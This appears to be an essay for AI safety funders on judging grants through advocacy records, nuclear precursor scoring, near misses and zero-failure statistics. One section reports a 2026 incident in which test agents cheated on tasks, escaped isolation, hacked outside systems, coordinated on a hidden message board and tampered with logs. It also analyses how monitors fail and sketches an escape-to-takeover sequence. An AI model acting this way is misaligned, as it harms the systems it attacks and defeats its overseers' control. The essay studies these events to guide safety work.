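| SB 53 left out the outside audits that SB 1047 had contained | Against, since supporters of a strong law had to give ground | Straw in the wind |
| OpenAI raised concerns about the bill | For, since its passage was no formality | Straw in the wind |
| Anthropic, a rival developer, endorsed it | Against, since this gave Newsom another reason to sign | Straw in the wind |
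| The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure blocking state AI laws | Neither, since any explanation of a working state law needs it | Hoop test, which every explanation passes |

Wiener's statement about the experts is weak evidence of their influence. He needed the signature of the governor who had appointed them, so he had good reason to credit them even if his own staff or the sponsors had drafted every line. Anthropic's endorsement is slightly better evidence. The company also pointed to the experts' approach when it explained its support, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

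A funder can learn more from comparing the two bills than from any row of the table. Both involved the same senator and governor, but by the time Newsom signed the second, he had a report from his own experts, a weaker text and the support of a leading developer. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill was weakened after tech companies lobbied, and his later *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) says that late amendments narrowed who qualified for protection. The report, the weaker text and the developer's support probably explain why the second bill succeeded where the first had failed. Advocates campaigned for both bills, so advocacy can't explain the difference, though it may still have been necessary.

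Nothing in the table separates the effect of the sponsors' work from that of Wiener's, so the table should barely change what a funder believed beforehand. To learn more, the funder would need dated drafts showing who first wrote each clause, and confidential interviews with the governor's staff about what would have led to a second veto. It should also ask who had helped the experts, because a grant for research that they relied on might have done as much for the law as a grant for lobbying.

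### What has happened since

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

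In February the emergency office still had no official reporting system and only gave contact details for submitting reports, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. Wiener said that month that it was too soon to judge the law. He was also defending it against President Trump's executive order discouraging states from regulating AI.

By November SB 53 had inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Ziosi et al., 2026). *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step, but says California must strengthen its means of evaluating AI models and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The report's 13 authors know the law well, but they aren't neutral judges of it. One helped lead the governor's expert group and now works at Anthropic, another has joined the state's emergency office, and two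 have moved to Coefficient Giving.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A funder that had backed audits in California, and finished evaluating its grant when Newsom signed SB 53 without an audit requirement, would have recorded that part of the campaign as a failure. The California campaign may have helped make audits acceptable elsewhere, or Illinois may have acted for its own reasons. The Illinois bill had support from both parties, safety advocates and industry, so a single grant is less likely to have been decisive there.

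### Judging the advocates or scoring the campaign

Teles and Schmitt think that funders should largely give up evaluating single campaigns and instead evaluate advocates over many years. The plan in a group's application describes what it will do if events go as expected, which they seldom do. A funder should look for the ability to notice change, understand opponents and adapt. It should spread its money over many strategies, judge them together over the longest period it can, and check whether victories last. For example, Congress passed a celebrated tax reform in 1986, but it was undone over the following years.

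A good evaluator of advocacy works like an intelligence analyst, piecing together a picture from sources that are all unreliable in different ways. Other people in the same policy network usually know who does good work, but rivals judge too harshly and friends too kindly. The evaluator needs years of contact with these people to tell the rivals from the friends.

Funders can't judge an advocacy group by its wins and losses alone. They would learn as little about its true success rate from 20 campaigns as they do from 20 milestones, and hardly any AI policy group has fought that many. They therefore also have to rely on what people say about the group. That is risky in a field where funders and grantees know each other socially, and a new group with few friends could easily be passed over.

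Evaluators who replied to the article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agreed that advocacy is hard to assess, but thought the article underrated their methods. They help clients write down how they expect change to happen, and later find out which assumption was wrong. This doesn't require a predictable political system, and a funder can do it for a single campaign.

In *Assessing Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2013), Ivan Barkhorn, Nathan Huttner and Jason Blau argue against relying on intuition. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition where the same patterns recur and they get long practice, as in chess. Politics offers little of either. An advocate who has just won with a publicity campaign may recommend publicity in every case.

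They score nine conditions from 1 to 5, both with and without the campaign. Three concern whether the issue gets onto the agenda: a working institution to adopt the policy, events that create demand for it, and a feasible solution. Five concern adoption: a flexible plan, strong leaders, influential allies, public support and powerful champions on the inside. The last is whether anyone can and will carry the policy out. The scores within each stage are averaged into a probability, and

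chance of success = agenda × adoption × implementation

Each user decides how to turn scores into probabilities. Let 1 mean 0% and 5 mean 100%, and give a hypothetical campaign 4 for the agenda and 3 for implementation. If it raises the adoption score from 3 to 4, the chance of success rises from

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.19 to 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 0.28

If 1 means 20% instead, the chance rises from 29% to 38%. The gain hardly changes, so the method is better at comparing campaigns than at predicting whether one will win.

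Barkhorn and colleagues multiply the stages because strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another. But they average the factors within each stage, so a strong factor can make up for a weak one. A bill with top marks for its plan, leaders, allies and public support would get an 80% chance of adoption even if no powerful politician supported it.

The method has helped at least one campaign correct a mistake. The Western Energy Project, which wanted to limit oil shale leasing on public land, realised from the scores that it had been courting officials who lacked the authority to do so. The estimated chance of success was about one in five without the project's involvement and one in two with it. The article also estimates that conservation groups contributed about 60% to a 2009 law protecting land in Wyoming, but that estimate came after the groups were known to have won. The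 article doesn't report how often campaigns with a given score succeeded, and its three authors helped develop the method at a consultancy that offers it to clients. Another consultancy, Arabella Advisors, tested the list and changed it to seven elements.

A funder can combine the two approaches. The scores take little effort to produce and help identify what a campaign lacks, while assessing advocates over the long term helps the funder decide whom to trust when the plan fails.

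### Indicators for AI policy work

Counts of meetings, briefings and press mentions measure how active a group was, but a group can raise them without influencing anyone. That is harder to do with the indicators below, though they take more effort to collect.

| Indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| A law or standard contains wording from the grantee's earlier, dated draft | Officials who had already decided may have borrowed it |
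| An official asked the grantee for help before a decision, and the decision followed the advice | The official may have wanted support for a choice already made |
| A legislator changed position and explained why to an interviewer whom the grantee didn't choose | People misremember their reasons, or flatter whoever helped them |
| Opponents changed their own plans because of the grantee | They may have reacted to the loudest group |
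| Two years later, the regulator has staff and money and uses its powers | Other groups may have fought for the budget |
| A developer changed a practice, and an outsider confirmed it | The developer may have planned the change anyway |

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives an example of the last kind. FAR.AI, a research group, showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge also reports that CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, adopted a data format from another grantee, the EvalEval Coalition.

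The grants announced on the page did not produce either success. The $500,000 for FAR.AI pays for new tests for European regulators, and the $63,000 for EvalEval pays for a public dashboard. The earlier results are good reasons to trust these groups, which is how Teles and Schmitt would use them, but a funder who counted them as returns on its money would be claiming credit for results that came before the grants.

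### From a proven contribution to a lower risk

Evidence that the audit grant was decisive makes it look much more cost-effective in hindsight. If the law passes, multiplying the remaining four links in the chain gives a fall in existential risk of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The funder then multiplies this by the chance that the law would not have passed without the grant.

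| What the funder knows | Expected fall in risk from the grant | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01 percentage points | $200 million |
| The bill passed | 0.033 percentage points | $60 million |
| It passed with the grantee's wording | 0.067 percentage points | $30 million |
| The grant was certainly decisive | 0.1 percentage points | $20 million |

These lower prices are for a campaign that won. A funder deciding whether to pay for ten more has to count the cost of the ones that will lose, so it should still plan on $200 million unless it has learned something about how the next campaigns will go.

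The whole improvement comes from the first link, so nobody has learned whether audits find dangerous flaws or whether those flaws could cause a catastrophe. Mayne allows a reviewer to stop early when earlier research has established the later steps. For example, a reviewer who confirms that children were vaccinated can assume they are immune, because previous programmes have shown that vaccination works. A reviewer can't make the same assumption about AI audits, because no earlier programme has shown that they prevent extinction.

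The details of real laws widen this gap. The Illinois audits will check whether developers follow their own safety plans, so an auditor could correctly report that a company has complied with a bad plan. The audits also don't begin until 2028, and by then the most dangerous systems may work quite differently. In California, SB 53 partly wrote into law what leading developers had already promised to do, so even a sponsor who was decisive in passing it may have changed those developers' behaviour only a little.

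A funder also cannot infer the effect of SB 53 from what happened after it passed. Ziosi and her co-authors note that in the following year, AI models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Without the law, there might have been more such incidents, or just as many. Ziosi's team sees the law's main purpose as producing evidence for better laws later. If they are right, most of its benefit depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. If an audit law instead reassured people enough to release a dangerous system, proof that the grant was decisive in passing it would show that the funder had helped to raise the risk.

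## Learning from precursor events and near misses

Funders can't use votes, tests or interviews to determine how likely a missed flaw is to cause an existential catastrophe, which is the last link in the audit grant's chain. Nuclear engineers have a milder version of this problem because severe reactor accidents are rare. They study precursors, events that complete part of the sequence leading to a catastrophe, and estimate how likely the rest of the sequence was. A near miss is a precursor that stopped short of serious harm, by design or by luck.

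### How nuclear regulators score an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The programme estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure.

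The first step is to choose which events to study. American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and screeners rejected 141 because they met none of the screening criteria, such as the failure of a safety system. Analysts studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. Inspectors had found a tenth that no plant had filed an event report about, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

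For each event, analysts adjust a computer model of that plant. They treat whatever failed as certain to fail, and give everything that worked its ordinary chance of failing. The model then calculates the conditional probability of core damage, meaning its probability given what had already gone wrong. When a safety system was broken for months but nothing happened that required it, analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

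Take a hypothetical plant that loses its outside power while one of its two emergency generators is in pieces for maintenance. The second generator starts and the crew shuts the reactor down safely. The analyst treats the power cut and the missing generator as certain. Core damage would then have needed three more failures: the second generator (0.03), a steam-driven cooling pump (0.1) and the crew's attempt to restore power in time (0.2). The conditional probability is

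0.03 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0006

If both generators had been available, both would have had to fail. Assuming they fail independently, the probability would have been 0.000018, so the maintenance made the power cut about 33 times as dangerous.

The NRC normally classes an event with a probability of at least one in a million as a precursor. An event with a probability of at least one in a thousand is a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page also calls events with a probability of at least one in 10,000 "important". The hypothetical power cut is therefore an important precursor but not a significant one.

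The threshold is sometimes higher for events that force a reactor to shut down. When a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant's reactor in March 2024, analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million. The fire didn't count as a precursor because the NRC's minimum for that plant is 18 in a million, the probability of core damage after a lasting loss of its normal cooling.

The most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, where cracks and damage to the top of the reactor vessel, together with other faults, scored 0.006. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 scored 0.4.

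### From single events to a rate

Analysts can estimate how often core damage should occur by dividing the sum of these probabilities by the number of reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). For example, a hypothetical fleet of 100 reactors that has run for ten years without an accident has accumulated 1,000 reactor-years.

| Precursors | Number | Probability of core damage in each | Total |
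|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Moderate | 5 | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| Mild | 50 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| All | 56 | | 0.010 |

The estimated rate is 0.010 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one per 100,000. The accident-free record alone could not have shown this, because a fleet ten times as dangerous would still have had a 90% chance of the same record.

The first real study of nuclear accident precursors examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, puts the resulting estimate at 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 0.16 per 1,000, about a fourteenth as high. He credits part of the fall to more reliable equipment and extra protection, but he warns against reading a long-run trend into the programme's reports, because analysts kept changing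 the screening rules and the models.

A few events usually account for most of the total risk. Of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two account for about 65% of the risk. Davis-Besse accounts for about 24% of the total for the 20 years to 2018, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019). If analysts had scored that event three times as high, the 20-year total would have risen by almost half.

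The sum can also include the same danger twice. A broken generator and a power cut might together cause one accident, but if they happen at different times, analysts will score both.

### A hazard and a barrier

A near miss shows that a hazard is real, but it may also show that a barrier held. A funder therefore needs to know what kept the event from becoming a catastrophe before deciding whether the risk is higher or lower than it seemed.

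Suppose a funder thinks the chance of a certain kind of accident starting each year is either 10% or 1%, and considers the two equally likely. The funder also thinks the barrier against it is equally likely to be strong, failing 1% of the time, or weak, failing 50% of the time. Averaging over these possibilities gives a 1.4% chance each year that an accident starts and gets past the barrier. Now suppose an accident starts but does no harm.

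| What the investigation finds | Chance that the barrier fails next time | Yearly chance that an accident gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 26% | 1.4% |
| The barrier stopped it | 17% | 1.6% |
| It ended by chance before reaching the barrier | 26% | 2.3% |
| It got past the barrier and luck prevented harm | 49% | 4.5% |

Even if the barrier worked, the funder should slightly raise its estimate of the risk, because the accident now seems much more likely to start. If the funder had already known how often such accidents start, seeing the barrier hold would have lowered the estimate by about a third.

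Real events rarely fit into one row. At Browns Ferry, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the wiring, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. The crew saved it with other pumps. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that nobody had tested this backup equipment as thoroughly as the safety systems, and that a single mistake could have used up the little time the crew had. The crew was skilful, but the plant's designers deserve no credit for the outcome. The NRC calculated that another fire disabling as much equipment would have a 39% chance of damaging the core.

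### Why near misses reassure people

After a near miss, people often notice only that nothing terrible happened. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, people read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. People's ratings of the lucky manager were much closer to their ratings of the successful manager than to those of the manager whose mission failed.

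In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. One group also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Both groups had the same figures for the chance of damage, so the earlier storms should have made no difference, but the group that knew about them was more willing to drive on.

The way someone describes a near miss can reverse this effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin distinguished near misses seen as disasters that didn't happen from those seen as disasters that almost happened. People were more inclined to take precautions when the account drew attention to how close the harm had come. A funder could therefore ask grantees to write down what else would have had to fail for a disaster to occur, as the nuclear analysts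 do.

NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle when it came to treat the loss of insulating foam from the fuel tank as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off Columbia's tank during launch and damaged a wing. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. Investigators found that foam had come off in more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. They knew of six earlier flights on which foam had broken away from the same part of the tank, the latest three months before Columbia's launch.

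Six safe flights were weak evidence. If foam from that part of the tank destroyed one shuttle in seven, six in a row would still come home 40% of the time:

(6/7)⁶ ≈ 0.40

False alarms of nuclear war show how much it matters why a catastrophe was avoided. In November 1979 a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, so the checks worked as intended. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. A less sceptical officer might have reported an attack, but Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

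Serious false alarms could have been quite dangerous even though none has led to a nuclear war. If each had a 2% chance of starting a war, there would still be an 82% chance that none of ten alarms would start one.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

AI developers had a serious near miss in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran many copies as agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, and intended to isolate them from the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

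No human directed the attack. Many of the agents were stuck on test questions and looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they got it. The scoring system did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

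Agents that OpenAI had assigned separate tasks worked together through an improvised message board. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an independent investigation, says that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that some tried to tamper with logs. Agents also broke into an application on another cloud service, Modal, and from 13 July they attacked OpenAI's own research network, where they gained full control of one computer cluster. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

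In late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the crash didn't know what the board was or why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had built another one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

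### Steps completed and barriers left

There is no agreed sequence of steps from an AI incident to human extinction. The one below is a hypothetical example, compared with the July breach.

| Step | In July 2026 | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue a result by forbidden means | Completed | Training failed to prevent it, though some agents refused |
| They escape their isolated environment | Completed | Isolation failed |
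| They work together without anyone stopping them | Completed for about 11 days | OpenAI had not switched on its main monitoring for these tests |
| They take over outside computers | Completed on a small scale | Hugging Face's defences failed at first |
| They secure copies of themselves or resources that nobody can take away | Not in OpenAI's account | Unclear |
| They resist attempts to stop them | Not in OpenAI's account | OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July |
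| They cause irreversible harm worldwide | No | Unclear |

Most of the barriers that held were late ones. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July prompted an internal investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

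Luck probably mattered too. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had chosen that goal to limit the damage an escape could do. Agents with the same abilities and a more ambitious goal might have tried to secure resources or avoid shutdown. The incident doesn't show whether they would have succeeded, because it never tested the later barriers.

### What the breach means for grants

Funders can compare the incident with the assumptions behind their grants.

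| What the grant pays for | Assumption | Bearing of the July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI systems that cheat | Cheating on tests can lead to real harm | Strong support |
| Better isolation for AI systems | Existing isolation may not hold | Strong support, though new designs could fail too |
| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | Monitors would raise the alarm in time | Some support |
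| A law requiring audits before release | The danger comes after release | Contrary evidence |
| Independent investigation of incidents | Developers will let outsiders see enough | Mixed |

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI tested this afterwards, with a monitor it had improved using what it learned from the incident, and an attack that the designers have studied is easier to catch than a new one. OpenAI also found that agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software setup it uses for its public products. That suggests some protections were available but unused, and a grant to invent new ones wouldn't have solved that problem.

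The breach involved a model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release, so an audit required before release would never have examined it. This weakens the case for the hypothetical audit grant. If half of the danger the grant was meant to address comes from models still inside a company, the grant's estimated effect halves and its cost per percentage point doubles to $400 million. The campaign could respond by asking for a law that also covers internal use.

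It is also evidence about the audit chain's assumption that a developer has a 50% chance of fixing a flaw. OpenAI delayed training runs, tightened isolation and required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or training. Staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. A funder might raise the 50% for flaws that have caused a public embarrassment, but the weak response to the signs in May is a reason to keep it low for flaws that only an auditor has noticed.

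### Incomplete reports

Nuclear analysts hear about most serious events because plants must report them by law and inspectors work at every site. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Even so, faults can stay hidden for years. Of the 90 precursors between 2009 and 2018 that involved faulty equipment or conditions, 23 involved a fault that had lasted at least a decade, and in nine of those the fault dated back to the plant's construction.

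AI developers have much more control over what outsiders learn. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days on behalf of METR, a research group that tests AI systems. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network.

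A reader of an online post about the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for these restrictions. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access the US transport safety board gets after a crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies won't agree. Funders have good reason to support this, because they can't judge whether skill or luck ended an incident if the company decides which days an investigator may study.

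Better reporting will also make trends harder to interpret at first. Suppose the true number of near misses falls from 20 a year to 10, while the share that companies disclose rises from 20% to 60%. The public count would rise from four to six, so a programme that had halved near misses would appear to have failed.

### No agreed accident sequence

Sattison says that a precursor programme needs risk models mature enough to give confidence that analysts have identified the possible accidents. Nuclear analysts have these models for each plant. For AI, one analyst might give the last three steps in the July sequence chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.001, and so score the breach at one in 100,000. Another might give them 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0001, and score it at one in 100 million. Only the first analyst would call the breach a precursor under the NRC's usual threshold.

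Researchers don't even agree on what the sequence leads to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found no common definition of losing control of AI, and warn that this makes early warnings hard to identify and false alarms more likely. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The July breach was probably a deviation. But that label only describes the harm done, and a nuclear analyst would also want to know how likely the event was to get worse.

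Scoring could still help funders rank incidents. Two analysts whose scores for the July breach differ a thousandfold may agree that it was more serious than an agent cheating inside its test environment. They could also agree on which barrier contributed most to the score, and a funder can act on that without a reliable estimate of the total risk.

Unlike reactor pumps, which can't time their failures to coincide with other faults, the July agents searched for weaknesses and shared what they found. Multiplying ordinary failure rates would understate the danger from a system that keeps trying until it finds a way through. The NRC's programme avoids a similar problem by excluding security reports, so it offers no ready method for scoring an intelligent opponent.

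Some routes to catastrophe may have no visible precursors. A programme that tracks precursors might record nothing before a catastrophe caused by the sudden jumps in ability or the deception that Wentworth describes. Funding only work on problems that have already produced incidents would leave these routes uncovered. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the July investigators calls the breach a major warning shot and says it might be the last. That is a personal opinion, but a funder who waits for another warning before acting may not get one.

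### The anthropic shadow

Survivors may also undercount past dangers because they could only have survived the milder ones. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Let *P* be the probability that some disaster happened in the past, such as a huge asteroid impact, and *Q* the chance that humanity's line would have survived it. Among the possible histories that contain survivors, the share with the disaster in their past is

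*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If a disaster's probability, *P*, is 0.5 and the chance of surviving it, *Q*, is 0.1, only 9% of the surviving histories contain the disaster, although it happened in half of all histories. Survivors who estimated the disaster's probability from their own past would tend to greatly underestimate it.

Critics accept the formula but deny that survivors should correct for it in this way. The chance that no disaster occurred is 1 − *P*, however deadly the disaster would have been. If survivors count their own existence as evidence, a clean record supports a low *P* as strongly for them as for someone watching from another planet. Christopher King argues in *Anthropically Blind* (2023) that people deciding in advance how to interpret their survival wouldn't choose to ignore it. Jessica Taylor argues in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) that even SSA, a theory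 often thought to support the shadow, gives no reason to believe in it.

The firing squad example raised the same dispute about survival as evidence, but here it makes more difference. Suppose *P* is either 0.1 or 0.5, and *Q* is still 0.1. For the critics, a clean record favours 0.1 over 0.5 by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. For someone who takes survival as given, the factor is only about 1.09.

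For most AI incidents, though, the anthropic shadow is small enough for a funder to ignore. If near misses occur at random and each has a probability *c* of killing everyone, survivors will on average see a fraction 1 − *c* of the near misses that the true rate would predict. They would miss 90% of them if *c* were 0.9, but only 0.1% if it were 0.001, which is still a hundred times the higher of the two scores for the July breach. A developer that kept one serious incident secret would distort the record far more.

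## Evaluating prevention programmes when success means nothing happens

Engineers, arms control officials and counter-terrorism agencies also work to prevent disasters that may never happen. Unlike extinction, most of these disasters can recur and leave people to study them. But people in these fields still have to judge much of their work from long periods when nothing went wrong.

### What a clean record can show

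A surgeon may need to know how dangerous an operation is when no patient has yet died from it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule. If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. The limit is the probability *p* at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

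(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%. Similarly, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the risk was the same every year, that record rules out a yearly chance above about 3.7%. A yearly chance of 3% is still possible, and would make an attack in the next century about 95% likely.

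It takes much longer to find out whether a programme has reduced a risk that was already small. Suppose a programme either halves a yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% or does nothing. To get a likelihood ratio of 10 from quiet years alone, a funder would need

*n* = ln 10 / ln (0.995 / 0.99) ≈ 460 years

Even if the programme works, there is only a 10% chance of 460 years without a disaster. Each disaster would count against the programme, so the evidence would typically take about 1,500 years to reach a ratio of 10.

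*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as an estimate of the risk, as a cautious funder might, can lead to poor decisions later. For example, two hypothetical dangers that have never caused a disaster, one with a 50-year record and the other with a 500-year record, have upper limits of 6% and 0.6% a year. A funder who treated these as estimates would spend far more on the first danger, though the only known difference between the two is the length of the record. The paper recommends starting from everything already known about each danger and keeping the whole range of uncertainty.

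### The limits of testing

Software that flies an airliner is expected to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure isn't enough for a reliable estimate.

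Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't save enough time. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% between the first fix and the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent errors show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

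They also give a formula for someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If the only evidence is a test in which a software program ran for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Anyone more confident than that needs a reason from outside the test, such as a simple design that engineers understand well.

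A method's record of producing safe systems is also fairly weak evidence that its next system will be safe. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). An AI developer whose last ten models were all safe could claim an 11/12 chance that the next one will be safe, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be. This estimate assumes the next model is like the earlier ones, but developers usually train a new model to do things the old ones couldn't.

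Engineers hoped to get around these limits by having separate teams write versions of the same program. If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and they fail independently, two will fail together only once in a million. But both papers report that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, even for teams that never spoke to each other.

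The same problem could affect two AI systems that monitor a third. Suppose 1% of attacks are hard to recognise, and each monitor independently misses half of those and catches all the others. Each then misses 0.5% of attacks. Multiplying these rates suggests that 0.0025% of attacks will get past both monitors, but 0.25% will, which is 100 times as many.

### The Year 2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and transport on 1 January 2000. American government and business spent about $100 billion on repairs, and estimates of the worldwide cost range from about $300 billion to $500 billion. The day passed with only minor faults.

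Some countries had done much less to prepare, which gave researchers a rough comparison group. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. That September an American Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. In November a British group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but the countries named in these warnings had hardly any trouble either.

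In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin concluded that most of the money spent specifically on the Y2K problem was wasted. Besides the poorly prepared countries, he pointed to schools and small businesses that had done little to prepare and reopened in January with few problems. He would still have repaired in advance the few systems that could never be allowed to stop, but would have fixed the rest only if they failed.

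Quiggin also thought that the evidence was clear by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year, and no critical system had failed. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, so about twice as many should follow in 2000. Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was therefore also zero. However, when no failures are observed, the true expected number could be as high as three (the same 3 as in 3/*n*), so the 1999 record was compatible with five or six critical failures in 2000. It was good evidence against a general collapse, but much weaker evidence that no power station would fail.

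The same Senate committee, the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defended the spending. Its report *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and offered four explanations. Outsiders had known little about how much other countries depended on computers or how well they had prepared. Countries that started late had done more in the last two months than anyone realised, often using tools and lessons from those that started early. Multinational companies had repaired their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to act. Emergency plans, such as switching to manual operation, had worked better than expected.

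If these explanations are right, Italy was a poor comparison group because it had received part of the treatment. Motorola, for example, paid for extra support for paging and radio networks there over the new year. Quiggin replied that if a country could borrow other people's work so easily, Australia should have done the same. That is reasonable advice for one country, but not every country can follow it, because somebody has to do the work first.

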